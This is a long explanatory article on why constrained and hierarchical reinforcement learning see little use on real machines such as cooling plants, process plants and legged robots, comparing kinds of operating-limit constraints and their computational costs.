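# Why constrained reinforcement learning is rarely used in real physical systems

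## What constrained and hierarchical reinforcement learning are

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. After the controller acts, a number called the reward measures how well the action turned out, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward over time. In constrained RL, the algorithm must also keep one or more measured costs, such as overheating or excess force on a joint, below set limits. Hierarchical RL splits the controller into a level that picks intermediate goals and a level that carries them out. Engineers who put learned controllers on real robots and plants mostly keep them within limits by other means, even though physical machines have limits to respect and long jobs to do, and researchers have written a great deal about both methods. Most of the definitions needed to explain why are illustrated here with a building's cooling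 plant.

### A cooling plant as a decision problem

Many large buildings cool their air with chilled water. A chiller plant (refrigeration machines, pumps and cooling towers) removes the heat the water picks up and releases it outdoors. Most plants follow fixed rules, called the Sequence of Operations, that switch equipment on and off and give each piece a target value, or setpoint. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane let a learned controller choose the setpoints at two real sites, a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. With the controller, energy use was about 9% lower than under the rules at one site and 13% lower at the other.

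The *state* is the information the controller has at a given moment, here 50 numbers, mostly temperatures, flow rates and on/off readings, updated every five minutes. The *action* is the group of settings it may choose, here 12 quantities such as each chiller's water temperature and the number of pumps running. The *reward* is minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. In most current work, a neural network outputs the action directly. Luo and colleagues instead trained networks to predict the consequences of an action and had the controller search up to 100,000 candidates at each step.

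Since an action's effects can outlast the step in which the controller takes it, RL algorithms maximise the *return*, the reward summed over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over everything uncertain, including weather, occupancy, and any randomness in the policy. With γ = 0.99, a kilowatt-hour saved one hour (12 steps) from now counts about 89% as much as one saved immediately, and one saved a day from now counts under 6%. Luo and colleagues dropped discounting (γ = 1) and summed over a fixed horizon, partly because facility managers find a horizon easier to understand.

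A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain all the information that helps predict the next state. A real plant satisfies this only roughly, because its sensors never capture everything.

### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a second number at every step, the cost $c_t$, and a cost limit $d$. The problem becomes

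$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected accumulated cost is at most $d$. If there are several costs, each can have its own limit.

The standard reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which studies a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, that must minimise one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. These objectives matter in managing queues and traffic, where it is natural to limit averages. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, also credit Altman with the basic result that, if there are finitely many states and actions and some policy meets the limits, there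 is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose its actions partly at random.

For the plant, suppose the chilled water should stay at or below 45°F. Let $c_t$ be 1 in any five-minute step when the water is warmer than that and 0 otherwise, and take γ = 1 over a day of 288 steps. Then $J_C$ is the expected number of too-warm steps per day, and $d = 3$ tolerates fifteen minutes of them. But it tolerates them on average. A policy that lets the water run warm for 30 steps on one day in ten, and never on the other nine, has $J_C = 3$ and meets the limit exactly. (This version is only an illustration. Luo and colleagues limited the predicted maximum temperature over the coming minutes, which is one of several other ways to state such a requirement.)

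Whether the bad tenth day matters depends on what the limit protects. Office workers may put up with it, but Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, where exceeding the limit once can do irreversible damage. A *hard constraint* must hold at every step, while a *soft constraint* can be violated at times, as long as it holds on average or with high probability. The textbook CMDP constraint is soft, though people new to the term "constrained RL" tend to assume it is hard.

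The distinction between explicit and implicit constraints probably matters more to a working engineer. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, calls a constraint explicit if a formula can check it for each action, and implicit if it depends on how a complicated system will respond. The cooling controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. "Set this chiller between 40 and 52°F" is explicit, so software can check it before sending the command, and Luo and colleagues guaranteed limits of that type. A limit on the water temperature some minutes later is implicit because it also depends on weather and load. The controller used predictions to try to meet those limits, with no guarantee, and the operators accepted a small amount of violation.

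### Why a penalty is something else

A simpler alternative to a constraint is a *reward penalty*, which subtracts $w \cdot c_t$ from the reward, with a hand-picked weight $w$, and leaves the rest of training unchanged. For the plant, choosing $w$ means deciding how many kilowatt-hours five minutes of warm water are worth. Facility managers do not think in those terms, and Luo and colleagues report that specific penalty values were very hard to elicit. Managers can at least discuss a limit of fifteen minutes a day.

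Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for deep learning in general. A penalty weight sets a trade-off and only indirectly determines the level of violation, so reaching a desired level means guessing a weight, training, checking the result and guessing again. In their example, which asks for a neural network with half of its parameters removed, a systematic search needed seven full training runs. They also point out that lowering $w$ relaxes a requirement as surely as raising $d$ does, but is easier to mistake for routine tuning. This concern about accountability seems right for safety limits. They still recommend penalties for mere preferences, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data.

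Sometimes no weight works. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example. The system starts in the left state with probability 3/4 and in the right state otherwise, and only the first step counts. Starting on the right gives +1 on both the reward and a second score. From the left, the policy can stay and get 0 on both, or move right and get +1 in reward but −1 on the second score. The average of the second score must not fall below zero.

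- Always moving gives a second score of −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, which breaks the limit.
- Never moving is allowed, with an average reward of 0.25.
- Moving one time in three brings the second score to exactly zero and the reward to 0.5, the best that the limit permits.

Merging the two scores with a weight $w$ makes a move worth $1 - w$. The best policy always moves when $w$ is below 1 and never moves when $w$ is above 1. At exactly 1 every policy ties, so no weight singles out the policy that moves one time in three. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that this limit extends beyond this toy problem, because constrained MDPs belong to a class of problems that, in general, no reward function fixed over time can express.

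This is of limited importance for machines. The optimal policy in the example flips a weighted coin, and according to the same post, randomisation is hard to justify in engineering, where people want to know why a controller did what it did. Ruling out randomness creates a computational problem, since even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently on large problems). The units and the tuning are stronger practical reasons to use constraints.

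Most constrained training algorithms adjust the penalty weight during training. This adjustable weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, rises while the accumulated cost exceeds $d$ and falls when the cost is below $d$. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier stays at its starting value.

### Constrained RL within safe RL

Constrained RL belongs to a wider family called *safe RL*, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define as learning policies that maximise expected return where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during deployment concerns the finished policy, while safety during training concerns every attempt the learner makes before then. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement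 Learning* states that a learner with no prior knowledge of its surroundings will inevitably break constraints during training, because it finds out where they are by trial and error.

Simulation removes most of that difficulty. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei note that researchers typically train RL agents mostly or entirely in simulators, where a crash harms nobody. The three expected training to shift to the real world, so they proposed constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration. In the cooling project, Luo and colleagues had no simulator of sufficient quality. Their controller learned on occupied buildings, was retrained every day, and tried an exploratory action 5% of the time. It was running the cooling while it trained, so the limits had to hold throughout.

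Constrained RL is a branch of safe RL in which the training algorithm itself handles the limits. Other branches optimise for the worst case or for a measure of risk, or use outside knowledge to guide exploration. Safe RL also includes safeguards outside the policy. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and blocks or changes unsafe ones. A *fallback controller* is a trusted conventional controller that takes over when a limit is reached. The cooling plants had both. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could modify an action, and the old Sequence of Operations resumed control if the learned controller broke a limit by too much or found no permissible action.

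By this usage, the cooling controller hardly counts as constrained RL, even though Luo and colleagues write their problem as a constrained optimisation. Training only taught the networks to predict energy use and the highest or lowest value each sensor would reach, with no multiplier to weigh constraint violations against reward. The controller enforced the limits afterwards by rejecting every candidate action whose predicted reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, broke one. Published work often blurs the difference between training with constraints and enforcing them afterwards, and a count of real-world constrained RL systems depends heavily on whether it includes the second kind.

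### Hierarchical RL

In hierarchical RL, a high-level policy chooses subgoals or skills, and a lower-level policy turns each choice into detailed actions. This is attractive for long tasks. At the cooling plants, chillers were not to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so a controller that acts every five minutes has to judge the consequences of a switch 24 steps ahead, while its other settings need only five to fifteen minutes of foresight. A high-level policy that decides once every two hours has to look only one step ahead. It also makes far fewer decisions, so it is easier to work out which of them led to the result, and it can reuse skills that the lower level has already learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) mentions four-legged robots with a separate policy for each skill and a trained high-level policy that selects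 among them. The cooling controller also had two levels, but only the lower one was learned; Luo and colleagues wrote the upper one by hand, as a set of rules for how many chillers to run.

### What counts as deployment

Papers in this field use "real-world" for anything from an afternoon's test of a robot in a corridor to a product with paying customers. Tang and colleagues' survey grades robotics work on a six-level scale. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent of each level for a cooling controller.

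| Level | Where the method has worked | A cooling controller at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only | Runs on a software model of a plant |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions | Runs one test rig under one load |
| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions | Runs the rig under many loads and faults |
| 3 | Confined real-world operation | Runs one or two actual buildings for a season |
| 4 | Diverse, representative real-world operation | Runs many kinds of building in many climates |
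| 5 | Commercial product | Customers buy it and rely on it |

On this reading, the cooling trials are at level 3. Each ran for three months in a working building, alternating daily between the learned controller and the old rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes them as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

Tang and colleagues admit that the grades can be subjective, because many papers describe a single real-world trial, and a high grade does not mean that the task was difficult. The scale also doesn't measure how a system stays within its limits. A walking robot can reach level 5 with only reward penalties and a conventional emergency stop, in which case its success is not evidence for constrained training.

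### The path of a constraint

A constraint, such as a limit on water temperature in a cooling plant, passes through five stages. First, somebody has to *state* it in a form that a computer can evaluate, such as a cost and a limit. *Training* then has to produce a policy that satisfies it. If training took place in a simulator, the policy has to keep satisfying it after *transfer* to the real machine, which behaves differently (the sim-to-real gap). *Verification* has to give whoever is responsible for the machine good reason to believe that the limit will hold, before anything depends on it. Finally, the limit has to hold during *operation*, for months or years, while parts wear and sensors drift.

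The stages interfere with one another. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own thermometer read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the supply line, so a setpoint of 45°F delivered water at 43°F. The learned controller picked up this discrepancy from data and chose a setpoint of 47°F, which brought the master sensor's reading to its limit of 45°F. If the engineers had applied the limit to the chiller's own reading, the same policy would have violated it.

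## How often these methods are used on physical systems

Published accounts of learned controllers in working industrial plants are rare, but RL is well established in commercial four-legged robots. Constrained RL is probably rarer than RL in general, though the evidence is indirect because the main reviews do not count its uses.

Four sources give a rough picture of how often these methods are used. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) covers industries such as chemicals, steel, oil and food. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) mainly reports one experiment but also counts earlier trials of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) control in real buildings. Some of those trials used RL and others used model predictive control (MPC), a standard industrial method that repeatedly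 optimises a short plan on a model of the plant, with limits written into the optimisation. Tang and colleagues survey robotics, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* has a chapter on field applications outside robotics, games and language models.

| Source | Coverage | Studies | On real equipment | Constrained or hierarchical RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paz Ramos and Busboom | Process industries, through 2024 | 62, from 192 records | A minority, with no total given | One labelled constrained and one hierarchical, among 52 in the summary tables |
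| *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* | HVAC trials, to early 2024 | 12 in homes; in commercial buildings, 14 with MPC and 3 with RL | All | Not counted |
| Tang and colleagues | Robotics, to 2024 | Mainly papers with some real-world success | Graded on the 0–5 scale | No category for constraints |
| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* | Other field uses, to March 2026 | Selected cases | Rare, and few well documented | Includes a constrained MDP for video encoding |

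### Process plants

Paz Ramos and Busboom, of the Munich University of Applied Sciences, found 192 records in two databases. They discarded 2 duplicates, 25 records that were not peer reviewed, 50 whose titles and abstracts were off topic, and 53 more after reading the full text. About half of the remaining 62 studies deal with process control and a fifth with scheduling.

The review recorded each study's technological context, such as simulation, a digital twin (a detailed simulation of a particular plant) or online deployment. It gives a figure only for digital twins, which four studies (6.4%) used, but reports that most applications are "primarily validated in simulated environments".

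The individual studies they describe are consistent with this. In the clearest case of control on real equipment, a learned controller ran an experimental three-tank rig in real time after preliminary training in simulation. In another study, RL chose settings for forging hot steel in advance and the researchers checked them by experiment, but RL did not run the press. Paz Ramos and Busboom found no large-scale validation in working mines and very little at real power plants.

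The summary tables cover 52 of the 62 studies. One entry, a method for controlling a chemical reactor, is labelled "constrained", and another, for managing energy in a steelworks, is labelled "hierarchical". Neither description mentions a trial on a working plant. Such short labels miss some studies that handle limits under another name, so the tally shows only that constrained RL is not a prominent category in this literature.

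*Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that comes closer to using constrained RL on process hardware. An algorithm that its developers call constrained RL tuned a PID controller, the most common type in industry. A PID controller corrects an error according to its present size, its accumulated past and its rate of change, and three numbers called gains set how strongly each part counts. The algorithm chose the gains first on an approximate model and then on a pilot-scale system of tanks, while the PID controller continued to operate the equipment.

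Whether this counts as constrained RL is debatable. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which treats each choice as a separate decision and ignores its effect on later states, so no cost builds up over time as it does in a CMDP. Many of the tuning methods in the same review hold each gain within a fixed interval. When a gain reaches the edge of its interval, the algorithm reverses the sign of the gradient so that training pushes the gain back inside. This explicitly limits the gains but doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting temperature or pressure.

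Another tank experiment in the review compared learned tuning with a commercial auto-tuner from Honeywell. The learned version was better at following its targets, handling disturbances and staying within its input limits, but it needed 30 to 50 minutes of training, compared with about 10 for the Honeywell product.

### Buildings and other field uses

By early 2024, 14 field trials of MPC and 3 of RL had been published for commercial buildings. The gap is unsurprising, because MPC is older and represents constraints explicitly. But 14 is also few for a method that dominates constrained control in the process industries, so part of the difficulty must come from buildings themselves or from the cost of field trials, and would affect any advanced controller. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) has since reported a trial in homes that compares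 the two methods directly.

Most of the field cases in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, other than those on buildings and robots, concern recommendations, bidding, pricing, dispatch and stock. One of them is a deployed constrained MDP, but it doesn't control a machine. DeepMind and YouTube trained a controller to decide how heavily to compress each frame of a video. The reward is the finished video's picture quality, and the constraint is to keep its bitrate (the data it uses per second) under a target.

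The developers first tried a Lagrange multiplier, but it was hard to tune and gave poor results, partly because no single multiplier suits every video and bitrate target. They then trained the controller by comparing each attempt with the running average of its earlier attempts at the same video and target. An attempt scores +1 if it beats that average and −1 if it does not. The comparison puts excess over the bitrate target before quality, so the controller learns to respect the limit before it improves the picture.

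On 3,062 test videos, the basic version exceeded the target 20% of the time, compared with 64% for the standard encoder. It exceeded the target by more than 5% in only 2% of cases. On YouTube's live traffic, the method cut bitrate by an average of 4%. This is a success for a constrained formulation, but missing the limit in this application only uses a little extra bandwidth, whereas a pressure vessel that exceeded its limit in one run out of five would be unusable.

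### The recipe behind working robots

Tang and colleagues found that RL was most mature in four-legged robots. By 2024, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had reported using it in their robots' controllers, for work including industrial inspection, last-mile delivery and rescue. RL for city driving was still confined to simulation or tightly restricted field tests.

The walking controllers share much of their training method. Engineers train the policy in a simulator and then put it on the robot without further learning, which researchers call *zero-shot transfer*. To narrow the sim-to-real gap, they record how the robot's motors respond and add a model of them to the simulator. They also vary the simulated robot's physical properties during training so that the policy cannot rely on one exact set of values.

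For rough ground, teams also make the simulated terrain harder as the policy improves, and many train two policies in sequence. The first receives exact information about the terrain, which a real robot would not have, and the second learns to reproduce the first's behaviour from realistic sensor readings.

The learning algorithm is usually a standard one. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) lists Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic for walking and running robots. PPO limits how far the policy can change in one update. It is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns from data the current policy has just produced and needs new data after each update. Collecting that much data on a real robot would be impractical, but a simulator can produce it easily. Designers also shape the reward, adding terms for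 partial progress so that the learner gets useful feedback before it has mastered the whole task. Penalties are easy to add alongside these terms.

This recipe works without explicit constraints, which set limits on costs. Some research groups have added such constraints to it on legged robots, but a company that already has a working controller needs a reason to change.

Hierarchical control is easier to find on these machines. Tang and colleagues cite seven papers on four-legged robots that place a learned policy above a conventional, model-based controller. The policy may choose joint positions, leg poses, gait timing or longer manoeuvres, and the conventional controller carries them out and absorbs disturbances. In one of the seven, a trained policy also selects among learned skills. So layered control is common on robot hardware, but systems with more than one learned level seem to be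 much rarer.

Tang and colleagues classify papers by the robot's task, its actions and observations, reward type, simulator use and algorithm type, but not by whether training included constraints, so their survey cannot show how many real robots used constrained RL. Ter and colleagues repeat the six-level scale a year later without adding a count, and describe constrained RL and safety filters as methods still under development.

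### Rarely constrained in training does not mean unlimited

The reviews support the claim that RL is rarely deployed in process plants and buildings, but not that it is rarely deployed on four-legged robots. They also make it likely that constrained RL is rarer still. Most of the evidence suggests that deployed RL controllers do have limits, although discussions of this subject often wrongly infer from the rarity of constrained RL that they have none.

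A policy trained without constraints can still run inside a system that stops it from breaking a limit, as the cooling controller did in the trials by Luo and colleagues. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, field deployments usually have guardrails against costly exploration and give the learner control over only a narrow range of decisions. Paz Ramos and Busboom observe that industries with strong safety or quality requirements favour model-based safety layers and combinations of RL with MPC.

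*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes one such combination, in which a high-level RL policy sets an economic schedule and an MPC system beneath it keeps the process within its constraints. It also says that satisfying constraints in expectation, as a CMDP normally does, is "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". If that is right, some engineers avoid constrained training because their limits are stricter than the ones it handles, so its absence is weak evidence that a plant's engineers neglect safety.

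### What process-control practitioners expect

In *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak of Collaborative Systems Integration judge deep RL (RL with neural networks) unlikely to replace PID or MPC. They hold that an industrial control technology must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible, and they find that deep RL does not fully meet these requirements.

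A controller is *offset-free* if it eventually brings a measurement exactly to its target, even under a steady disturbance. A learned policy that holds chilled water at 45.5°F when the target is 45°F might earn almost the maximum reward and still not be offset-free. A controller is *nominally stable* if it makes the plant settle down when the plant behaves as the controller's model predicts. Bloor and colleagues at Imperial College London agree that both properties remain critical in practice and that standard RL does not by itself provide them.

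Badgwell and Bartusiak do think RL might be useful for tuning existing controllers, advising operators when a process is upset or changing state, and managing plant-wide disturbances such as the weather. Their scepticism carries some weight because Badgwell is not hostile to the idea; he is a co-inventor on a patent for tuning PID controllers with deep RL. But it is the opinion of two people at one firm, and the newest work they cite is from 2022. Paz Ramos and Busboom are more hopeful and expect RL to become a foundation of smart manufacturing, though they too see it as an extension of existing control systems.

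### How far the counts can be trusted

Companies have little reason to publish how their controllers work. Alibaba, for example, has described a learned system that decides restocking for more than 100,000 products in its Tmall online store, but its paper omits implementation details for confidentiality. A factory could have used constrained RL for years without publishing anything.

Searches of academic databases would miss such a factory, and they miss some published work too. Paz Ramos and Busboom excluded everything without peer review, which removes most of what vendors and plant operators write. They also mention a learned controller that their search terms missed, built for a mineral thickener (a tank that separates solids from liquid). Their figures describe the research literature well but do not measure the share of plants that use RL. The small number of reports is weak evidence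 that few systems exist and no evidence that there are none.

Other errors make the field look more successful than it is. Papers tend to report the trials that worked. A trial can also overstate a controller's savings, a problem identified in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026). For instance, a controller that lets one floor run cool in winter may save energy partly because heat leaks in from the floors around it. The saving would shrink if the controller ran the whole building.

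Inconsistent terminology makes it harder to tell how often these methods are used on physical systems. Paz Ramos and Busboom write in their conclusions that RL "is being deployed" in process control, a few paragraphs before they report that most of it has only run in simulation. Reviews also define "safe RL" differently. Devarakonda and colleagues apply the term to control with either deterministic or probabilistic safety constraints, including CMDPs, whereas Bloor and colleagues reserve it for methods that prevent violations along each path the system takes, including while it learns. A controller that meets its constraint only on average could count as safe RL in one review and not in the other, so counting the papers that use the term would not produce a meaningful total.

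## Turning an operating limit into a constraint

An engineer who says that a motor must not overheat usually means that it should never happen, or happen too rarely to matter in practice. A standard CMDP constraint would cap only the average, like the limit on warm water in the cooling example.

Suppose each episode is a working day, the cost is 1 for every second the motor spends above its rated temperature, and the average cost must not exceed 25 per day. Policy A overheats the motor for 25 seconds every day. Policy B keeps it cool on 95% of days and overheats it for 500 seconds on the other 5%, which is about 18 days a year if the machine runs daily. B's average cost is 0.05 × 500 = 25, so both policies meet the limit, and training will favor B if it earns even slightly more reward.

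*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) contains a smaller version of this problem. The budget is 0.5, one action always costs 0.5, and a second has a random cost that averages 0.5. Each episode stops once its cost exceeds the budget, so the second action is the worse choice. Algorithms that limit only the expected cost still converge to it.

Trained neural networks do the same. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach a goal under an ordinary average-cost constraint. The mean cost ended slightly below the budget, but individual episodes often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than double the budget. A second version, which penalised only the cost above the budget, had an expected excess of almost zero and lost relatively little reward.

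### The main types of constraint

Let $C = \sum_t \gamma^t c_t$ be the cost accumulated over an episode. With γ = 1 and the motor's limit of 25, the main alternatives are:

| Constraint | Formula | Plain meaning | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accumulated cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | Hot time averages at most 25 seconds a day | Passes | Passes |
| Limit at every step | $c_t \le 0$ for every $t$ | The motor never runs hot | Fails every day | Fails on 5% of days |
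| Limit on the probability of violation | $\Pr(C > 25) \le 0.01$ | At most 1 day in 100 exceeds 25 seconds | Passes (0%) | Fails (5%) |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(C) \le 25$ | The worst 5% of days average at most 25 seconds | Passes (25) | Fails (500) |
| Almost-sure satisfaction | $\Pr(C \le 25) = 1$ | No day exceeds 25 seconds, except with probability zero | Passes | Fails |

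A limit on probability, or *chance constraint*, counts bad days but ignores how bad they are. If B's bad days lasted 5,000 seconds instead of 500, its violation probability would still be 5%. CVaR would rise tenfold, because it averages over the worst share β of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}(C) = \min_{z}\Big\{ z + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The result depends on β. Over the worst 10% of B's days, half of which are cool, CVaR is 250.

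A limit on the probability of violation must also specify the period it covers. A 0.1% chance of violation at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent steps. A *joint* chance constraint instead limits the probability of any violation during the whole episode.

The per-step limit reverses the ranking of the two policies. If any overheating ruins a seal, A ruins one every day, while B does so on only one day in 20. So the five constraints can't simply be ranked from lax to strict, and the engineer has to know what the limit protects before choosing one.

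Researchers have mostly worked on the type of constraint in the first row. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists 46 representative entries by type of constraint. Of these, 22 limit expected accumulated cost, four use joint chance constraints and two require an accumulated limit to hold almost surely. The survey explains that expected cost is popular because it has the same mathematical form as the return, so an algorithm can multiply the cost by a weight and merge it with the return.

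### What discounting does to late violations

Discounting weakens an average limit further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 1,000 counts about 0.00004 times as much as one at the start (0.99^1000). A policy that stayed within the limit for 1,000 steps and then broke it at every step forever would have a discounted total of only about 0.004 violations. A cooling plant that acts every five minutes reaches step 1,000 after three and a half days, and a robot that acts 50 times a second reaches it in 20 seconds.

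The discount factor also changes what the limit means. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a limit of 25 permits violations at a quarter of all steps. An engineer who reused the limit of 25 from the motor example would greatly loosen the requirement without noticing.

Designers can discount cost less than reward, or leave cost undiscounted. But as Wachi and colleagues show, cost and reward combine neatly into a single return when they share a discount factor, and Lagrange-multiplier methods developed from that combination.

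For a machine that runs indefinitely, the natural alternative is the long-run average cost per step:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) points out that a bound on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce a bound on long-run average cost. Its example is a wireless transmitter that minimises its average power while keeping average delay under a bound. The long-run bound accounts for late violations, but policy B would still satisfy it.

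### Why the best policy may flip a coin

In the earlier example with two states, the best policy under an average limit had to choose partly at random. The reason is that each deterministic policy produces one pair of reward and cost, while randomising reaches the points in between. On a machine, this can mean frequent violations. If a slow mode makes 100 parts a day at a cost of 10 and a fast mode makes 160 at a cost of 40, a policy that tosses a coin each morning averages 130 parts and exactly meets a limit of 25, but it exceeds 25 on half of all days. (Alternating the modes would give the same averages, but the policy would need to remember yesterday's mode.)

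Chance constraints can also require a randomized policy. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-step problem in which making an attempt has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time, while making no attempt has no cost and always ends unsafely. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the only optimal policy is to make the attempt with probability 50%.

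Their larger example is a simulated delivery robot that must safely reach its target with a probability of at least 60% while using little energy. Under the standard chance-constrained policy, the robot occasionally abandons a delivery, because an abandoned run uses little energy, and takes a long, cautious route the rest of the time. Schmid and colleagues instead minimised the energy used in successful runs only. Over 1,000 simulations, the average for a successful run fell from 21.8 to 19.7, but failed runs may use more energy.

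Whether giving up on staying within a limit is a fault depends on the limit. If a building reaches 26°C in summer instead of 23°C, it can cool down again and the energy saving is real. But saving fuel doesn't benefit an airline if the aircraft crashes.

### Where an average is the right limit

For many operating limits, the average is what matters. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists money, uptime and equipment life among the reasons for constraints, alongside the immediate safety of people. It also says that operators commonly accept small violations in return for a large improvement in performance.

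Energy use and routine wear add up over months, so the day on which they occur matters little. Policies A and B each have an expected total of 9,125 hot seconds a year. If B's bad days are independent of each other, its yearly total will fall within about 2,100 seconds of that figure in roughly two years out of three. The two policies are therefore nearly interchangeable for a part whose life depends on total hot running time, and a chance constraint on each day would rule out B needlessly.

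This reply works only if the cost measures the damage. Motor insulation ages much faster at 40 degrees above its rating than at five, but a cost that counts seconds above the rating rises at the same rate in both cases.

### What stricter constraints cost

Average limits are also much easier to compute with. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, note that a CMDP with known transition probabilities is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. This works because expected cost adds up from step to step. The probability of exceeding 25 hot seconds can't be added up this way, because one more hot second is harmless after a cool morning but breaks the limit if the motor has already been hot for 25. The policy therefore has to know how much of the budget is left as well as the state of the machine.

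Most of the stricter versions are NP-hard in general:

- The NP-hardness of CMDPs without randomisation persists even if the plan is only two steps long, according to *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022).
- McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the accumulated cost never to exceed the budget at any moment. Finding even a non-trivial approximation to the best policy is NP-hard.
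- *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the cost still to come from individual states. Finding a near-optimal policy that depends only on the current state is NP-hard, even with a little slack in both reward and limits.
- *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) proves NP-hardness for joint probability limits on several long-run averages.
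- CVaR is the mildest case. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) found that it adds no computational complexity when there is one quantity to control, though with several the problem becomes NP-hard.

These results describe the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. McMahan and Zhu show that their problem becomes tractable when costs can be written with few digits. The motor's remaining budget can take 26 values, from 0 to 25, so tracking it multiplies the number of states by only 26. Ten such limits would multiply it by 26 to the power 10, or about 140 trillion, which is a problem for a plant with dozens of sensors. However, a neural-network policy has no general guarantee of reaching the optimum even under an average limit, so a designer who chooses a stricter constraint gives up less than the theory suggests.

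Approximations reduce the computation but make the controller more cautious than anyone asked for. One that Wachi and colleagues describe replaces the probability of any violation with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller:

$$\Pr(\text{any } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of unsafe steps}\big]$$

If a typical violation lasts 20 steps, capping the expected number of violating steps at 0.01 holds the probability of a violation to about 0.0005, which is 20 times stricter than the intended 1%. Another approximation uses Markov's inequality, $\Pr(C \ge 25) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/25$. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% this way requires an average cost of at most 0.25. Policy A never exceeds 25, but its average cost is 100 times that limit.

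The first approximation becomes exact if a violation can happen only once per episode. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) ends the episode at the first damaging event, so the expected number of such events equals the probability of one. This works for a crash, but some plants keep running after a violation. For those, the designer can add a yes/no variable to the state that records whether a violation has occurred, and count only the first. A CMDP can therefore express a limit on the probability of collision, but only after someone has redesigned its state and cost function.

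Castellano and colleagues go further and require the probability of damage to be zero, an almost-sure limit, because they consider average limits unsatisfactory for safety-critical applications. Their algorithm rules out any action it finds can lead to unavoidable damage. But on a real drone, a strong enough gust can turn almost any action into a crash, so an almost-sure limit, taken literally, may leave the controller with no allowed action.

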